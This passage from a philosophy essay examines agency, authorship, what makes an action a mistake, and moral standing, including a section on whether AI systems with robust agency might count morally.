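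In their model, neural networks carry out functions X and Y, which depend on physical settings such as the strengths of connections between neurons. A separate sequence of symbols specifies an equation that the functions should satisfy, such as XY = YX. For example, suppose that X adds 3 and Y doubles. Starting from 1, doubling and then adding gives 5, while adding and then doubling gives 8. The difference of −3 is an error, and the system adjusts its settings to remove it, perhaps by reducing the 3 to 0. If the symbols change, they specify a new equation, and the settings start to move again. In simplified form,

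$$x_{t+1}=p\big(x_t,\varepsilon(c_t)\big),\qquad c_{t+1}=P(c_t,w_t)$$

where c is the sequence of symbols, ε is the error, and w stands for other variables that affect the symbols. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law P with the "I" that begins an action. They hold that c does not supervene on the settings, that the lower-level laws alone do not determine what the system does, and that the system nevertheless breaks no physical law.

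Whether these claims fit together depends on what the lower level includes. The position of a thermostat's dial supervenes on the thermostat as a whole but not on its metal strip, since someone can turn the dial without changing the strip. If some physical part of the system stores the symbols, they too supervene on the whole. One law, y_{t+1} = F(y_t), then covers the whole system, where y stands for all the physical variables, including that store. By Ohmura and colleagues' own reasoning, the agent level has no further effect. If nothing physical stores the symbols, two systems could be alike in every particle and go on to behave differently. The agent's laws would then be independent, but this is strong emergence, and physical causes would no longer be sufficient for physical effects.

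This dilemma is an inference from their equations. They say the model is physically implementable, which suggests that they would accept the first option. The model is then an interesting physicalist account of how a system might change its own goals, but it does not free the agent from physics. It also does not give the agent the alternatives List describes, because P is a deterministic law at the psychological level, and List accepts that determinism at that level would take away free will.

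### Authorship

Perhaps a person can be the author of an action without having had an alternative. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson gave what became the standard account of authorship. A woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. This desire and belief are her reason, and Davidson argued that they must also cause her to flip the switch. She could have wanted light and still flipped the switch only to signal to a friend outside. In Davidson's view, one of these becomes the reason she acted on by causing her action.

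This account suits physicalists, since Davidson also held that every mental event is a physical event. But he recognised that a desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the kind of chain that intentional action requires.

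One common proposal is that the intention must guide the movement. A climber who was deliberately letting go would tighten his grip again if he changed his mind, whereas the nervous climber's hands would open anyway. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. But Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and stimulates his nerves to produce the intended movements. The movements follow the man's intentions closely, yet it is doubtful that he makes them, because the scientist decides each time whether to cooperate. We could exclude causal chains that pass through another agent's decision, but a definition of agency that did so would be circular.

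Thomas Nagel, Jennifer Hornsby and Helen Steward raise the more basic objection that even a normal causal chain contains no agent. It contains only a desire, a belief, an intention and a movement, each causing the next. Nagel wrote in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that action viewed from the outside seems to become one more part of the flow of events. Hornsby argued that no series of events inside a person adds up to the person's doing something. This is the worry about horizontal reduction, which attributes to a part what the whole did.

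Steward links the complaint to determinism. List (2023) explains in *Agential possibilities* that, for Steward, to act is to settle something that was not settled before, such as whether to have coffee or tea. She thinks nothing would be left to settle in a deterministic universe, and concludes that it would contain no agents, free or unfree. List agrees that agents settle things but thinks that agent-level possibilities leave them enough to settle even in a deterministic universe.

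David Velleman accepted in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that the standard account leaves out the agent. He imagines meeting an old friend to resolve a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of grievances had already hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had caused and guided what he said. But he would not say that he had decided to end it.

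Velleman argued that an agent who takes part in an action weighs his motives against one another and adds his support to those that give him the best reason to act. He then argued that a mental state, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, can do this, and that what the desire contributes counts as the agent's own contribution. People can stand back from their anger or ambition and ask whether to act on it, but they cannot stand back from this desire in the same way, because asking for reasons already exercises it.

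A critic can object that this desire is one more state in the causal chain, and that someone who compulsively justifies everything she does might find it as alien as any other desire. Velleman has shown, at most, that she cannot reason her way out of it. But the objection may demand too much. An account of digestion can explain what the stomach does in terms of acid and enzymes without leaving out the stomach. Similarly, if people have parts, something those parts do must amount to the person's acting, and Velleman has at least proposed what it is.

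Velleman's answer restores the person as the author of their decisions, but it is not a general account of agents. He was explaining what he called full-blooded human action, which he distinguished from mere activity. His explanation depends on a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which a bacterium lacks and a cat probably lacks too.

### Mistaken or merely unusual

Acting for a reason makes it possible to get things wrong. Someone who knew the state of every transistor in an overheated calculator could predict that it would show 58 for 7 × 8, and might also know that this rarely happens, but neither fact makes 58 a mistake. If every calculator overheated, 58 would be the usual answer but still wrong.

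Saul Kripke made a similar point about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). A person is disposed to give some wrong answers, so her dispositions cannot by themselves determine what she ought to answer. Kripke said that a machine malfunctions relative to what its designer intended, which only raises the same question about the designer.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan offered a better physical standard, based on history. On her account, a biological part's function is the effect that explains why its ancestors survived and reproduced. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them fail, so failure can be normal. The standard involves only physical processes, but most of them are in the past. If an exact copy of a real heart formed by chance, it would have no function and could not malfunction. We therefore could not tell from a complete description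 of the present particles whether anything had gone wrong.

Barandiaran and colleagues' standard depends less on history, because a bacterium that swims away from food makes a mistake by damaging the processes that keep it alive. But this explains only mistakes about survival. A mother who runs into a burning house risks her life, yet she makes no mistake by her own standards.

An algorithmic description comes with a broader standard. For the woman deciding how to get to work, walking has an expected utility of −3. If the bus is worth 0 to her, walking is a mistake, however often she does it. But this judgment depends on what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish what someone wants. To call her walk a mistake, we also have to assume something about how rational she is.

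Davidson thought this was unavoidable, because we can attribute beliefs and desires to someone only by finding her more or less reasonable, and physics has no corresponding standard. He inferred that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones, even though every mental event is physical. If he was right, a physicist could describe every event in a person's life in physical terms and still lack the concepts to identify that person's mistakes.

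An algorithm also takes its goal as given. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. An algorithm could follow this pattern of concern flawlessly. Parfit thought the man irrational, whereas many followers of David Hume think that reason can criticise how people pursue their ultimate aims but not the aims themselves. The algorithmic account therefore leaves out the most important reasons if Parfit is right, but is complete on this point if the Humeans are.

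Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, think that norms must also make a physical difference. In their example, a man called Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. If the organisation of his body is enough to get him up the hill, they argue, his goal and the standards that come with it are superfluous. Their "participation criterion" requires that measurement could in principle distinguish goal-directed behaviour from behaviour without a goal. The difference must not come from physiology that already has a complete explanation of its own. They predict that goals show up as extra unpredictability in the body, which nudges the organism toward its goal and speeds up the production of entropy.

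Their theory has the merit of being testable. But a standard can apply to an action without exerting a force. The rules of chess, for example, can make a move illegal without pushing the bishop. The player's knowledge of the rules guides her hand, and that knowledge may well be a state of her brain. Extra randomness is also an odd sign of a goal, since randomness alone would push Sid downhill as readily as uphill, so the direction of the nudge would still need an explanation.

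### Who counts

A being has moral standing if its interests or choices count morally for its own sake. Smashing a thermostat may wrong its owner, but hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the thermostat. Moral standing differs from responsibility, since a newborn baby is responsible for nothing but still counts morally. List also separates responsibility from free will, arguing that great apes may choose freely but largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

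Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. Kicking a stone along a road does not harm it because nothing we do can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer. If Singer is right, a being that pursues goals but feels nothing has no more moral standing than the stone.

The ethicist Shelly Kagan disagrees in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). (This is a different Kagan from the one who classified systems by how they process information.) He thinks a being with preferences and plans could have moral standing even if it felt nothing, because others could still wrong it by interfering with what it was trying to do.

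Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, are more cautious. They describe two routes by which AI systems might come to matter morally, consciousness and what they call robust agency. The agency route has two premises. The first is that robust agency is enough for moral standing, and the second is that certain forms of planning, reasoning or action selection are enough for robust agency and will exist in some AI systems in the near future. Robust agency goes well beyond having a goal, and might require beliefs, desires and intentions, or the ability to reflect on them. Long, Sebo and colleagues claim only that there is a realistic chance that both premises are true, and that AI companies should therefore start to prepare.

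These views disagree about whether anything can matter to a being that has no experiences. The question arises for List because he holds that a system could in principle choose freely without experiencing anything. Kagan's supporters can point out that we often want things that will never affect our experience. A dying man may want his children to do well after his death, and many people think this wish deserves some weight even though he will never know whether it came true. Singer's supporters can answer that the man was conscious when he formed the wish, so his case does not show that a wish would count without consciousness.

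David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) suggests a position between them. He imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain. Killing one for a trivial benefit seems seriously wrong. This is a good objection to the view that moral standing requires the ability to suffer or enjoy things, but it does not show that agency is enough, because the Vulcans are also conscious. Chalmers himself thinks consciousness is what matters.

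A successful reduction would not undermine any of these views. Pain would still hurt if it were a state of the nervous system, and someone could still frustrate a plan that was a pattern of brain activity. Moral standing would lose its basis only if eliminativists were right that there are no pains or plans.

Definitions of agency can cause more trouble than reduction does. Suppose that everything with a Markov blanket is an agent, as the free energy principle may imply, and that being an agent is enough for moral standing. Then a stone has moral standing, and we may wrong it by kicking it. This conclusion follows from combining the two claims, which Friston and Kagan do not do. Defenders of the broad definition can best reply that only some agents have moral standing, such as those that plan. That is sensible, but planning then determines which agents have standing, and the broad definition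 contributes nothing.

Saying that everything has a little moral standing would be worse. If each grain of sand had a billionth of a person's standing, a beach with a trillion grains would matter as much as a thousand people. Anyone who thinks standing comes in degrees therefore needs a threshold below which it is zero, or a reason why tiny amounts do not add up.

Frame-dependence raises a different problem. If a being's moral standing rests on its agency, and it is an agent only relative to a choice of boundary, variables and standards, then someone who wanted to mistreat it might choose a frame in which it is not an agent. Abel and colleagues argue that agency is frame-dependent, and the step from there to moral standing is again an inference.

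One reply is that we might choose a frame for moral questions by asking what moral standing is supposed to protect, just as the law measures a car's speed relative to the road because that speed is what endangers people. One possible rule is that a being counts morally if at least one frame that predicts its behaviour well makes it an agent of the relevant kind. Nobody could then exclude a being by choosing a convenient description, and requiring good predictions would exclude rocks. The rule would not settle every case, because two frames may predict equally well but imply different things about what the being wants. We would then know that it counts without knowing how to treat it well.

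People who ground standing in sentience can say they avoid this problem, because a burn hurts an animal however anyone describes the animal. If what an animal feels is a fact that does not depend on any frame, this is a considerable advantage. But someone still has to find out which beings feel anything, and much of the evidence comes from the same behaviour that observers use to identify agents. An animal that gives up food to avoid a shock, or tends a wound, gives us some reason to think both that it is in pain and that it has goals.
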